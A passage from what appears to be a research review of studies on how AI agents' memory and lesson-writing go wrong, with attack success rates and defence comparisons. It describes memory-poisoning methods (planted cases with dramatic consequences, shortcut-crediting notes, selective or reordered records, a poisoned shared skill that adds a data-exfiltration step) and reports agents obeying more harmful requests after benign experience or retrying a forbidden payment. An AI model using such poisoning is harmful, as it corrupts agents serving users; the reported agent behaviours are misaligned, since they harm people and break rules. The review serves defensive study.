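In *OEP* (Obsessive Experience Poisoning), Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested whether unusual cases lead to overbroad lessons, and whether a severe consequence makes this more likely. They added ten cases to an agent's conversation history before it wrote a lesson, then gave it 350 mathematics problems, 350 medical exam questions and 114 requests that required software tools. The attack success rate is the share of mathematics and medical questions that the agent got wrong because of the added cases or, for tool use, the share of requests on which it took unnecessary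 steps.

In one medical example, the cases described patients who would have died because someone overlooked the more dangerous explanation. The reflector concluded that a diagnosis should favour the condition with the worst possible consequences. When the agent later read about a traveller with fever, a rash and sore joints, it chose dengue over chikungunya because dengue is more dangerous. The correct answer was chikungunya.

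The table shows the attack success rate with GPT-4o when the cases included more or less of this material.

| What each case contained | Mathematics | Medicine | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | 8.86% | 5.26% | 7.02% |
| Problem and solution | 14.57% | 10.29% | 17.54% |
| Problem, solution and severe consequence | 59.14% | 52.00% | 71.93% |

The consequence also made the reflector much more likely to write the intended lesson. In mathematics, that rate rose from 19% to 77%.

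The comparison probably changes more than vividness, so it may not support the vividness model as strongly as it appears to. Wang and colleagues describe the cases as locally correct, but eight of the ten showed a standard or inferior method leading to a bad outcome, and only two showed the unusual method succeeding. In the published examples of failure, only the consequence shows that anything went wrong. One case describes an ordinary flight booking, followed by a hurricane that strands the traveller. Without the hurricane, the case gives no reason to check the weather. Removing the consequence therefore removes the evidence for the lesson along with the drama. A better test would keep the failure but make it mild, such as a flight that left an hour late.

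The instructions also favoured a cautious rule. They told the reflector to act as a safety analyst reading incident records and to give the single most important principle for avoiding similar failures. A reflector told to list what it had learned and when each lesson applies might have responded differently.

The severity of a possible loss can be a good reason to act on little evidence. A precaution is worthwhile if the probability that it prevents a loss, multiplied by the size of the loss, exceeds the cost of the precaution. If a weather check costs one cent and a ruined trip costs $3,000, the check is worthwhile if it saves more than one trip in 300,000. The reflector's rule to check the weather before every booking is arguably sensible, although the study counts the extra step as a successful attack. The check could help even a traveller with an indoor business meeting, for whom Wang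 and colleagues call it redundant, because a hurricane would ground that flight too.

The same argument doesn't justify the medical rule. The exam question is which disease is most likely, and being more dangerous doesn't make a disease more likely. A doctor could treat dengue as an urgent possibility to rule out and still consider chikungunya the better diagnosis. A reflector needs to judge danger and likelihood separately, which is harder with a batch consisting mostly of disasters because the batch doesn't show how often disasters happen.

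Much of the damage occurred even without a written lesson. When the agent read the ten cases without summarizing them, the attack success rate was 47% in mathematics, 34% in medicine and 65% in tool use, between two-thirds and nine-tenths of the rates with a written lesson. According to *The Memory Trap*, the agent applied the cases too broadly on its own, and writing a lesson made this worse.

The rule about bookings also lasted. After 50 further harmless requests, the attack success rate for tool use was still 72%. One likely reason is that an unnecessary weather check rarely makes a booking fail, so the agent gets no evidence against the rule.

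Four of the five models compared had similar success rates in mathematics, between 53% and 60%, while the smallest, GPT-4o-mini, had 31%. Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models may be more vulnerable. A lower rate in one small model is weak evidence for that, and their results with the newer GPT-5.4, tested on a different agent program, were mixed. Its accuracy fell from 99% to 29% in mathematics, but only from 93% to 69% in medicine.

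### Why ordinary cases weakened the effect

Those tests included only unusual cases. Wang and colleagues also mixed them with ordinary cases to which the unusual method didn't apply. The unusual cases had little influence when they made up a small share of the batch, but their influence rose steeply as that share grew and peaked when they made up the whole batch. The published chart shows this trend but doesn't give exact figures.

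This seems to contradict the tests on SkillClaw, in which three planted records among thirty put their lesson into the skill 91% of the time. The most likely explanation, which neither team tested, is that the other records differed in whether they contradicted the lesson. The ordinary spreadsheet runs in SkillClaw mostly didn't mention the planted step, so they gave the reflector no reason to reject it. But an ordinary medical case in which the milder disease is the right answer contradicts a rule to choose the most dangerous one, so adding more such cases should weaken the rule.

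Wang and colleagues describe the dilution with a formula. If a is the share of unusual cases, the unusual method's apparent success rate is

```
apparent success = a × (success in unusual cases)
                 + (1 − a) × (success in ordinary cases)
```

Suppose the unusual method always works in the unusual cases and works in 5% of ordinary ones. Its apparent success rate is 14.5% when unusual cases make up 10% of the batch, and 52.5% when they make up 50%. The rate increases linearly with the share of unusual cases, so it doesn't explain a steep rise. But suppose the standard method works in 90% of ordinary cases and never in the unusual ones, and the reflector has to recommend one method for everything. It should then switch to the unusual method once unusual cases exceed about 46% of the batch.

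A second possible explanation is that the reflector in OEP could write only one principle, so ordinary cases competed with unusual ones to shape it. SkillClaw's reflector was editing a skill with many instructions and could add a line without removing another.

The measures also differ, since the SkillClaw test counted whether a step appeared in the skill, while OEP's attack success rate requires a change in the agent's later behaviour. If the batches stayed the same size, a smaller share also meant fewer unusual cases. In a batch of ten, for example, a 10% share is one record, and one record rarely succeeded on SkillClaw either.

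An experiment could separate these explanations by keeping three unusual records fixed and adding 27 others. In one version the 27 would contradict the general rule, and in another they would concern unrelated tasks. If the content of the other records is what matters, the three should lose influence only in the first version. Running both versions with room for one lesson and again with room for ten would show how much limited space contributes.

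### Successes that agree across different tasks

In the second study, Zhang and colleagues built their SkillPoison experiments on successes instead of disasters. In each run, a shortcut was valid and the agent solved the task. The runs came from varied tasks and their outcomes were real, but the attacker chose the runs and added a note to each that credited the shortcut with the success.

One shortcut was to renumber the rows of a table after selecting some of them, which is correct when the task calls for new row numbers. But the resulting skill recommended renumbering after filtering, grouping or selecting rows in general. In a later task that required the original row numbers, the agent's program ran without an error but returned the wrong table.

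The table shows how often correct answers changed to the wrong answer that the shortcut gives, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the model.

| System and number of records | Logical inference | Paraphrases | Data-science code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace2Skill, 5 | 34.0% | 23.5% | 13.8% |
| Trace2Skill, 10 | 60.0% | 73.5% | 14.3% |
| Trace2Skill, 15 | 71.1% | 95.7% | 36.6% |
| AutoSkill, 5 | 15.3% | 1.3% | 2.2% |
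| AutoSkill, 10 | 24.0% | 12.4% | 26.2% |
| AutoSkill, 15 | 73.7% | 17.9% | 30.6% |

The effect grew with the number of agreeing records in every column. The systems appear to have read only the selected runs, as in the same team's tests of PoisonedEvolution, so no other runs counteracted the shortcut. The smallest batch had five records, so these figures can't show whether there is a threshold at two or three. For logical inference on AutoSkill and code on Trace2Skill, most of the growth came after the tenth record.

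Some of the tasks made the shortcuts look especially harmful. The shortcut gives the wrong answer on every logical-inference question used. In a more typical mixture, the shortcut would be right on some questions, so the same skill would do less damage. On AutoSkill, accuracy on paraphrases rose from 80% to 90% with five records, then fell to 58% with fifteen.

On AutoSkill, the damage to logical inference depended on both the notes crediting the shortcut and the agreement among records. Accuracy was 94% with ordinary successful records and 24% with the full method. It rose to 96% when Zhang and colleagues removed the notes, and also to 96% when they kept the notes but no longer organized the records to reinforce the shortcut across tasks. For code, removing either the notes or the agreement made a difference of less than four percentage points.

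One particularly important part of the notes described how the result would have differed if the agent had not used the shortcut. Without that part, the attack success rate on logical inference fell from 73.7% to 1.0% on AutoSkill and from 71.1% to 34.0% on Trace2Skill. The consequence described in these notes was mild, just a different answer to a language question. This makes it more plausible that the consequences in OEP worked partly because they showed the reflector what the method was for, and not only because they were severe. Neither team compared mild consequences with severe ones.

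Zhang and colleagues also tried their own adaptation of OEP on these tasks, and its success rate was between 0% and 21%. As with their version of PoisonedEvolution, this is only weak evidence against the original result, but it suggests that the high success rates in OEP depend on the tasks, the reflector's instructions or the wording of the cases.

The choice of model changed the results considerably, but in no consistent direction. With fifteen records, the success rate on paraphrases on Trace2Skill was 17% with GPT-5.5 and 96% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On AutoSkill, it was 52% with GPT-5.5 and 18% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

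### Five ways to change what a memory teaches

*MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways records can lead to a bad lesson, starting from invented scenarios with two competing actions. In one, a health check fails on a new software release. If the release is a trial that no customers are using, the operator should restart the service. Otherwise, the operator should return to the previous release.

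For each scenario they compared a normal memory with one that they had altered in one of five ways:

1. Content. They wrote the bad lesson into memory directly.
2. Evidence. The reflector read four records in both versions. One was the same in each, and in the altered version the other three were fabricated.
3. Scope. The reflector read six records that the scenario treats as true. The normal set showed where the action was right and where it wasn't. The altered set contained successes that made the action look right more widely.
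4. Selection. Nine records were available, and the reflector read four. The two versions had one record in common and differed in the other three.
5. Order. The reflector read the same six records one at a time, three for each action. The altered version ended with the three that supported the wrong action.

One model wrote the lesson, in at most 120 words, and then chose an action using only that lesson. Pan and colleagues counted only the questions that the model answered correctly both with no memory and with the normal memory. The attack success rate is the share of those questions on which the altered memory led to the wrong action. The table gives the results for multiple-choice questions.

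| Model | Content | Evidence | Scope | Selection | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 64.1% | 71.8% | 64.5% | 71.3% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 83.0% | 48.7% | 62.0% | 68.3% | 74.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 44.7% | 44.1% | 57.5% | 56.7% | 60.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.4% | 19.1% | 46.9% | 52.4% | 37.1% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 90.6% | 78.5% | 71.3% | 84.3% | 95.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 31.7% | 66.2% | 70.4% | 68.9% | 56.8% |

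All six models had higher average rates when they answered in their own words. The set of questions counted differed somewhat between the two formats and between models, so small differences in the rates mean little.

Fabricated records made up 75% of what the reflector read in the evidence condition, so it serves here mainly as a comparison, not as a test of a minority. For five of the six models, a one-sided selection of true records changed behaviour more often than fabricated records did, and for GLM-5.2 the two rates were almost equal. The gap was largest for Claude Sonnet 5, at 52% for selected true records and 19% for fabricated ones. The two conditions used different records and partly different scenarios, so something other than the truth of the records may have caused the gap. Still, checking that every record was true would not have removed any of the selected ones.

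As expected, altering the lesson's scope caused errors mainly on questions outside the original scope. With the altered lesson, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still chose correctly on 99.4% of questions within the original scope, but on only 26.7% of those outside it. Claude Sonnet 5 chose correctly on 100% and 52%, respectively. A test limited to cases like the original ones would have revealed almost nothing wrong with the lessons.

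For Claude and DeepSeek, writing the bad lesson directly into memory had less effect than letting the model derive it from selected records. In the published example, the directly written lesson is a single bare sentence. A lesson the model writes itself can include reasons and details from the records, which may make it more convincing, but Pan and colleagues didn't test this.

The models mostly followed their lessons. When a lesson derived from altered records favoured the wrong action, DeepSeek took that action on 84% to 92% of questions, depending on the condition, and Claude on 65% to 83%. When the lesson didn't favour it, the rates were 3% to 37% for DeepSeek and 2% to 11% for Claude. In *MemoryDojo*, by contrast, agents followed a planted instruction at most a quarter of the time after retrieving it. In MemForm the model always received the lesson, along with a question that the lesson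 directly addressed.

### When the reflector saw all nine records

In a further test based on the selection condition, Pan and colleagues gave the reflector all nine available records instead of the four chosen ones and asked the same questions.

| Records the reflector read | DeepSeek-V4-Flash correct | Claude Sonnet 5 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Four, from the altered selection | 28.8% | 47.6% |
| All nine | 96.2% | 93.7% |

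The records that had misled the models were still there. In the published example, the four chosen records led to the lesson that the operator should restart the service whenever a health check fails. The selection left out the records that showed when to return to the previous release. A reflector that sees only successful restarts can't be expected to account for the exceptions, so its lesson is reasonable given an unrepresentative sample. Most of the error arose when the records were selected, before the reflector read them.

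Those exceptions appear to have made up three of the nine records in that example. If so, a minority of records can also teach an agent something it should learn, because exceptions making up a third of the records were usually enough to restore the correct behaviour, even though most records showed the other action working.

There are two reasons for caution. First, as Pan and colleagues point out, reading nine records instead of four gives the reflector more evidence as well as a more balanced selection. Second, they chose only questions that the model already answered correctly without a memory, so a blank lesson would have scored 100%. When the full set contained evidence for both actions, the reflector may have weighed it well, or it may have written a vague lesson that left the model to rely on its prior belief. To tell these apart, the test would need questions that the model gets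 wrong without the right lesson.

Even so, the result is a reason to check how runs were selected when looking for the cause of a bad lesson. Selection can raise a minority's share, and it can also leave out every run that contradicts the minority. In that case, even a perfectly careful reflector could write the wrong rule.

This can happen without anyone choosing the records. Pan and colleagues simulated a memory that keeps only the most recent successes. By changing only when each event finished, they reproduced both the normal and the altered selections in all 144 scenarios. They controlled the timing deliberately, but a run of similar tasks could push older exceptions out of such a memory by chance. For example, an agent that works for one client all week may have only that client's runs left in memory on Friday.

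### The same records in a different order

In the order condition, the reflector received every record. In one scenario, a backup job had failed and left an unchecked copy of the data. Checking that copy had worked in three records, and running the backup again had worked in three, so the number of successes didn't favor either action. The right action was to check first, because the goal was to avoid losing a usable copy.

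The reflector updated its lesson after each record. Its instructions were to keep the current preference unless a new success conflicted with it, and then to make the smallest justified change. It also had to maintain a single preference and not invent conditions under which each action might be right. A reflector that follows these rules closely can switch its preference with every conflicting record and end up with the one the last such record supported.

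DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose correctly 77.5% of the time when the records were in random order and 42.1% when the three misleading records came last. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 83.5% and 62.4%. Pan and colleagues then fixed only the last record and shuffled the other five. DeepSeek chose the wrong action on 65.8% of questions when the last record supported that action and on 9.4% when the last record supported the right one.

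One record out of six therefore had far more influence than its share because of its position. Shuffling the other five still changed the outcome for 55.6% of questions when the last record was misleading and for 30.0% when it was sound.

The method of updating made an even larger difference. The table shows the attack success rate for the misleading order under four methods.

| How the reflector updated its lesson | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
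|---|---|---|
| Revised the current lesson after each record | 53.7% | 33.5% |
| Rewrote the lesson from all records so far, after each record | 52.3% | 14.2% |
| Gave newer records more weight | 99.3% | 58.0% |
| Read all six records together | 0.0% | 1.7% |

Reading the records together almost removed the effect. Trace2Skill also did better when it merged all its patches together, though by a much smaller margin. Order had no effect on an agent that stored the records separately and retrieved them by similarity. It retrieved the same records and gave the same answers in all 209 scenarios.

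An agent that learns from one run at a time can therefore give a minority too much weight because its runs came last. Giving newer records more weight makes sense when the environment has changed, for example after a client replaces its viewer, but it is a mistake when nothing has changed. Reading all the records together avoids the problem when there are six short ones. Pan and colleagues didn't test this on long histories, where an agent would have to select or summarize records first and could lose the exceptions in the process.

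## Learning from chance outcomes and from the agent's own errors

In the last two sections, researchers wrote, selected or reordered the misleading records. Agents also produce misleading records in ordinary use. For example, a reliable tool occasionally fails, and a reflector that reads about the failure may write a lesson advising against the tool. A controlled study has measured how often such a lesson changes the agent's next decision. Other studies have examined what happens after a wrong lesson enters memory, when it can shape the runs that would otherwise have corrected it.

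### One failure against hundreds of runs

In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) built 256 synthetic worlds. In each one, an agent repeats an office task, such as exporting sales records, using either of two tools. A log gives the results of each tool's last 180 to 365 runs. The better tool succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the worse one 50% to 70%. Both tools cost the same. The main test had three steps.

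1. A scripted agent reads the log and picks the better tool because it is more reliable. The tool fails with a temporary error.
2. A language model reads this run and writes a lesson, following ReasoningBank's instructions for failed runs with two small changes in wording.
3. A fresh session of the same model receives the log, the result of the last run and the lesson. It then names the tool it will use first in the next run.

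Other sessions received an irrelevant note instead, or the lesson the model wrote when the same scripted run succeeded. In a second version of the test, the scripted agent picked the worse tool. Nakayashiki published the design and analysis plan before collecting the data. Eleven models gave 90,084 valid answers across all versions.

One more failure should hardly matter after so many runs. In one sample world, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs and the worse one in 145 of 240. With the small-sample correction used earlier, another failure lowers the better tool's estimated success rate from 0.839 to 0.835, still well above the worse tool's 0.603. Nakayashiki accepted only worlds in which no single outcome could reverse the tools' ranking.

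Yet the models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time when they had the lesson from the failure, compared with 0.4% when they had either the irrelevant note or the lesson from a success. All three groups had the same log and the same information about the failure, so the difference came from the note.

The study's main estimate also accounts for any effect the last result has by itself. This estimate, called an interaction, compares how much the choice depends on that result when the memory holds a lesson and when it holds an irrelevant note.

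```
lesson from the last run:  11.6% after failure − 0.1% after success = 11.5
irrelevant note:            0.4% after failure − 0.1% after success =  0.3
interaction:               11.5 − 0.3 = 11.2 percentage points
```

Nakayashiki reports this as +0.112, with a 95% interval from 0.097 to 0.126.

The lesson had an effect only when the session was also told that the last run had failed. Sessions given the same lesson with a report that the last run had succeeded chose the worse tool 0.2% of the time. Part of the effect may therefore come from mentioning the failure twice, once in the report and once in the lesson. Printing one source's table twice also had a large effect on models in the tests with conflicting documents. A note that recorded the failure without any advice would separate the effect of repetition from that of the advice, but the study didn't include one.

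The interaction also depended on the log's wording. It was 4.2 points in the half of the worlds where the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events, and 18.1 points in the half where the log left this open. Without that statement, a reader might suspect that the tool is still broken, so switching isn't always a clear mistake. But if one tool normally works 84% of the time and the other 60%, switching helps only if there is more than a 29% chance that the better tool is still completely broken. Every prompt also listed both tools as operational that day. The same reasoning applied to the models with an irrelevant note, but they almost never switched.

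### Bad luck, good luck and borrowed advice

In one of the published examples, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote the sensible lesson that if one backup tool fails, the agent should try the other in the same run. In the next session, the agent applied this lesson to its first choice in a new run and started with a tool that had worked in 196 of 365 runs instead of one that had worked in 309. *The Memory Trap* would class this as applying a lesson too broadly rather than writing it too broadly.

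Grok 4.7 made an error when writing a lesson. After one failure, it called the historical success rate "a weak tie-break, not a health check", which is advice to distrust 180 runs because of one. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, described a failure as "expected variance" and recommended keeping the tool. Nakayashiki didn't count how often each kind of lesson occurred, so these examples show what can happen but not which kind is most common.

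When the scripted agent picked the worse tool and it succeeded, the lesson had almost no effect. A reflector with outcome bias might have praised that choice, since psychologists define outcome bias as judging a decision by its result instead of by what the person knew when making it. Models chose the worse tool 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with an irrelevant note. The interaction was 0.2 points, and its interval included zero.

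ReasoningBank's instructions may explain the difference. The reflector has to consider why a run failed and prefer concrete recovery procedures, which suggests that something needs to change. Two revised instructions reduced the effect, which fits this explanation. After a lucky success, by contrast, the log contains clear evidence against any advice to keep using the worse tool. But the scripts also differed in that the agent gave a reason for its good choice and none for its bad one, so the result doesn't show that lucky successes are harmless in general.

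### Which models followed the lesson

The models varied widely around this average. The table shows how often each chose the worse tool after a chance failure of the better one. In the last column, the note was an instruction to use the worse tool on every run, with no reason given.

| Model | Irrelevant note | Lesson from the failure | Bare instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4.3% | 39.1% | 51.0% |
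| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 27.7% | 50.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 0% | 16.9% | 48.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 12.5% | 41.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 0% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0% | 10.5% | 0.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0% | 5.1% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Nakayashiki's test detected an effect in the first six models. For the other five, the data rule out an interaction of 10 points or more but not a smaller one, and Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna probably had a small effect. Nakayashiki treats the results for single models as exploratory, but chance is a poor explanation for six detections. If none of the eleven models were affected, the test would detect an effect in one or more of them only about 6% of the time.

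Kimi K3 and Grok 4.7 almost never obeyed the bare instruction, but each followed the lesson in more than a tenth of cases. A lesson includes a reason and can look like something the agent has learned. Security tests that plant only bare instructions would have missed the problem in these two models.

Checking whether the lessons named the worse tool would not have predicted the damage either. Claude Opus 5.5 named that tool in 67% of its lessons from failures and never chose it, while Grok 4.7 named it in none. Each model read only its own lessons, so the study can't show whether the weaker results came from writing the lessons poorly or reading them poorly.

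The reflector here read a single run, as in ReasoningBank's default design, so the failure had a support of one but a share of 100%. The scripted agent had stated the tools' track records in that run, so the reflector had information beyond the one failure. A tool that works 84% of the time has a 97% chance of failing at least once in twenty runs, so an agent that writes a lesson after every failure will soon write one based on bad luck. Nakayashiki tested only one lesson, read once, so the effect of such a lesson on a memory full of others is unknown. The sessions also had an accurate log, which many agents lack.

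### How a lesson cuts off the evidence against it

Without such a log, one unlucky run can have a lasting effect. Suppose an agent has two tools it has never used. Tool A works 84% of the time and tool B 60%. The agent tries A first, and it fails. A's estimated success rate is now 1/3, while the estimate for the untried B is 1/2, so the agent switches to B. It goes back to A only if B's estimate falls below 1/3, which happens in about 21% of such histories. In the rest, the agent never uses the better tool again.

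In this example, the agent reads every result correctly, but its estimate for tool A stays low because it no longer tries A. Occasional retries would correct the estimate, but a lesson such as "avoid tool A" discourages them.

Du describes a similar case: an agent wrongly concludes that a request to some service always fails with a certain setting. The agent then avoids that request, so it never learns that the belief is wrong. Du calls this self-reinforcing error and expects it to do more damage the longer an agent stays in use. *Belief Memory* (2026) uses the same term for an agent that stores "API X failed" after a few timeouts and avoids the service in later sessions. Both cases are illustrations rather than measured results.

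Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) observed the start of such a process in *Learn2Play Bench*, where agents played 20 text games with unfamiliar hidden rules. In one game, players combine ingredients to make gems. After a single combination failed, a Claude Opus 5 agent that revised its own prompt added a rule to avoid many other combinations, including one that would have succeeded.

Li and colleagues argue that complete histories are safer than lessons because the agent can reinterpret them later. Their scores support this for Kimi K3 but not for Claude Opus 5. With Kimi K3, agents that kept full histories averaged 48.0 points, against 40.4 with Reflexion's critiques and 40.1 with ReasoningBank's lessons. With Claude Opus 5, the averages were 48.2 with full histories, 48.8 with Reflexion and 45.3 with ReasoningBank.

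### The self-confirmation trap

An agent's own mistakes can enter memory as advice. Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reflection*, call it a self-confirmation trap when an agent does something wrong during a run and the stored lesson recommends or justifies it. In their example, a customer-service agent tries to pay for a booking change with a travel certificate, which the rules forbid. When the system rejects the payment, the agent blames the order of its steps and stores advice to reorder them and try the certificate again. An accurate note that the payment failed would not count as a trap.

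Zhu and colleagues had three people check stored lessons from retail tasks against the original runs, without knowing which method had produced each lesson. Of the lessons an agent wrote from its own single runs, 22% were traps, compared with 16% for ReasoningBank, 11% for a variant that compares four runs of the same task, and 5% for a method that reviews lessons separately before storing them. All the tasks had at least one failed run, so these rates are probably higher than in ordinary use.

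They also measured a trap's effect by taking new tasks for which the agent had retrieved a confirmed trap and running them 60 times with the original lesson, 60 times without it and 60 times with a corrected version.

| Lesson in memory | Same error again | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 40% |
| Removed | 30% | 55% |
| Corrected | 20% | 65% |

The error came back in 30% of the runs even without the lesson, because the model was already prone to it. The lesson raised that rate by 20 percentage points. The exact size of that increase is uncertain without information on how much results varied between tasks.

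That tendency is one reason agreement among an agent's own runs can be weak evidence. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) describes an extreme case of repeated misdiagnosis in simulated household tasks. In 16 environments where an agent kept failing, it wrote 121 critiques of its attempts, and none mentioned the object the task was about. Each new attempt started from the correct task, but the agent went on acting on its earlier misreading.

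Dixit and colleagues found these environments by looking for repeated errors, so the zero isn't typical. The agent also had problems other than wrong diagnoses. When a program extracted the signs of failure from the log instead, 86% of the notes mentioned the right object, but the agent solved only three of the 16 environments.

### Errors that accumulate in raw records

An agent can carry its mistakes into later runs even if it never writes a lesson. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three agents that store past runs and retrieve the most similar ones as examples. One writes code to answer questions about health records, one plans a car's path, and one identifies attacks on a network. Most of the tests used GPT-4o-mini.

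Xiong and colleagues found that the more closely a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. They call this experience-following. This correlation alone doesn't prove copying, since similar tasks often have similar answers. Comparing what the agents stored gives better evidence that the content of the records matters.

| Runs added to the memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
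|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Only those that matched the right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing every run gave two of the three agents lower success rates than storing nothing new, although their memories grew from 100 or 180 records to more than 2,000. Storing only correct runs raised the success rates of all three. The differences were small for the network agent, which chooses from a list of attack types.

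To test whether errors build up, Xiong and colleagues reran the driving agent with the same retrieved examples, but replaced its stored paths with the correct ones. The original agent did worse than this error-free version from the start. When the original agent stored every run, the gap widened as it completed more tasks, so its errors were leading to more errors.

The driving agent retrieves only one record per task, so a single bad record can be all the experience it uses. Each run that copies the mistake adds another record like it, so an error that began in one record can come to look well supported.

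### From one lesson to the next

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe the same process with lessons. The agent follows a wrong lesson in its runs, and a reflector that reads those runs may write the same lesson again. They call this error reproduction, and it can continue after the agent deletes the original lesson.

One study compared agents that wrote guidance for each task and then discarded it with agents that kept it for later tasks. Both kept their records of past runs. Discarding the guidance gave better results in all four comparisons. With Llama-4-Scout, success on household tasks was 54.7% when the agent discarded its guidance and 26.7% when it kept it. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, the figures were 96.0% and 92.7%. This suggests that keeping guidance can hurt performance, but it doesn't isolate the effect of wrong guidance.

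Wang and colleagues have weaker direct evidence for error reproduction. They flagged a lesson if the agent's success rate was at least five percentage points lower on tasks where it retrieved the lesson than on other tasks. In most settings, lessons descended from flagged lessons were more likely to be flagged themselves, by up to 55 percentage points. But a lesson about difficult tasks would be flagged simply because the tasks are difficult, and so would later lessons about the same tasks. Wang and colleagues present the pattern as an association, not as proof of cause.

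A wrong lesson doesn't always do much immediate harm, either. In a test of 30 tasks in simulated apps, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded on 23% with no skills, 40% with correct skills and 20% with deliberately wrong ones, which is about one task fewer than with no skills.

### Harmless experience and harmful requests

An agent's records can also change its behaviour in situations those records don't cover. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents gather experience only from harmless tasks, then gave them harmful requests. On a set of browser tasks, the share of harmful requests that the agent carried out (the attack success rate) rose for all seven models after they gained experience. It rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o, from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 62% to 76% for Qwen3-32B.

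In a test where GPT-4o learned continuously, the rate rose from 37% to 51% with retrieved experience but only to 38% with equally long additional instructions, so the extra text in the prompt wasn't the cause. Retrieving more entries per task made the agent less safe. The rates rose early and stayed high, and safety continued to decline in tests of more than 800 steps.

Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the records all show how to complete tasks and none shows when to refuse, because no task called for refusal. By the standard set out earlier, such records are neutral on harmful requests and shouldn't affect how the agent answers them, but the agent behaves as if they supported a general rule to proceed.

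This is a uniform majority, but Zhao and colleagues came closer to testing a minority when they added experience from 50 harmful tasks to the harmless experience. With GPT-4o, records of completing the harmful tasks made the agent less safe still. Records of refusing them limited the rise in unsafe behaviour, but the agent applied refusals that were right for those tasks too broadly, and so failed more of its ordinary tasks. Zhao and colleagues didn't vary the number of harmful tasks, so the result can't show how few would have been enough.

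### Instructions and lessons in deployed agents

A deployed agent's memory file may gain the sentence "always enter totals as fixed numbers" in two ways. A user may have given the agent that instruction and the agent saved it, so one input changes many later runs, as the user intended. This is a stored instruction, like the bare command in Nakayashiki's study or the planted text in *MemoryDojo*. Or the agent may have distilled the sentence from three runs with one client. Only this second case shows a few experiences steering what the agent learns.

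The studies above used benchmarks and simulations. None documents a deployed agent whose behaviour changed because of a lesson it drew from a few of its own runs. A convincing report would need to include the runs the reflector read, the lesson it wrote, and the results of repeating later tasks with and without that lesson, as in the test by Zhu and colleagues.

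## Which safeguards have been tested

A safeguard can check where the records of an agent's runs came from or what they contain, change the instructions for writing a lesson from them, or review the lesson before it enters memory. Researchers have tried all of these, in two kinds of test. In security tests, they plant or select misleading records and count how often the bad lesson still gets through. In performance tests, there is no attacker, and they measure whether the agent completes more tasks. Good results on one kind don't guarantee good results on the other, since a safeguard that rejected every lesson would block all the bad ones but also keep the agent from learning anything.

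### Counting sources instead of records

The three planted records that put a harmful step into SkillClaw's skill all came from one author. To account for this, Chen and colleagues tried a gate that requires support from at least three users and three clusters before a proposed change enters the skill. A cluster is a group of records that seem to share an origin. The gate also rejects a change if a single source dominates the support, and it penalizes records whose wording overlaps heavily.

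The step that sends data out entered the skill in all 25 trials without the gate and in none with it. The gate also accepted a harmless change supported by five varied sessions, the only such case tested.

The drop to zero was close to guaranteed, because Chen and colleagues assumed that the records were already grouped correctly, and a rule that requires support from three clusters has to reject a change supported by one. They didn't test whether the clusters could be found correctly, which is the harder problem. Chen and colleagues point out that someone with several coordinated accounts might imitate diversity. The single harmless case is also little evidence of how often the gate rejects sound changes, since a gate that rejected half of them would still have an even chance of accepting that one.

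Counting the users whose runs support a lesson becomes less reliable once that lesson has spread. SkillClaw sends each new skill to everyone, so three users' runs may agree only because all three agents followed the same skill. Chen and colleagues warn about this loop but stopped after one round of updates. A program could partly avoid it by recording which version of the skill each run used and not counting runs that followed a lesson as support for that lesson. The agent in *EvoBelief* already has a rule against counting such runs.

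### Checking what the records contain

Pan and colleagues tested five defences with DeepSeek-V4-Flash against the five kinds of alteration in MemForm: a keyword filter, a procedure that sanitizes memory, a language model acting as judge, and adaptations of two existing systems, Task Shield and A-MemGuard. Task Shield checks that an agent's actions serve the user's task, and A-MemGuard protects agent memory. The table shows how often the altered memory still led to the wrong action.

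| Defence | Content | Evidence | Scope | Selection | Order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7% | 66.2% | 70.4% | 68.9% | 56.8% | 58.8% |
| Keyword filter | 31.7% | 66.2% | 70.4% | 68.9% | 56.8% | 58.8% |
| Sanitization | 31.7% | 66.2% | 70.4% | 68.9% | 55.2% | 58.5% |
| Model as judge | 30.7% | 65.3% | 69.5% | 68.2% | 53.6% | 57.5% |
| Task Shield | 30.3% | 60.7% | 63.8% | 63.6% | 53.0% | 54.3% |
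| A-MemGuard | 31.7% | 63.9% | 66.1% | 69.9% | 21.4% | 50.6% |

The keyword filter had no effect, presumably because nothing in the altered memories looked suspicious. A-MemGuard had the best average, but most of its improvement came from the order condition. Over the other four conditions it averaged 57.9%, against 59.3% with no defence. Task Shield did somewhat better on those four, at 54.6%. Results with Claude Sonnet 5 differed in detail, but the defences again left some alterations largely effective.

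The defences seemed to do little harm when memories were normal. Task Shield caused errors on 1.2% of questions and A-MemGuard on 2.4%. However, the test included only questions that the model answered correctly without a memory, so it doesn't measure how many useful lessons a defence removes.

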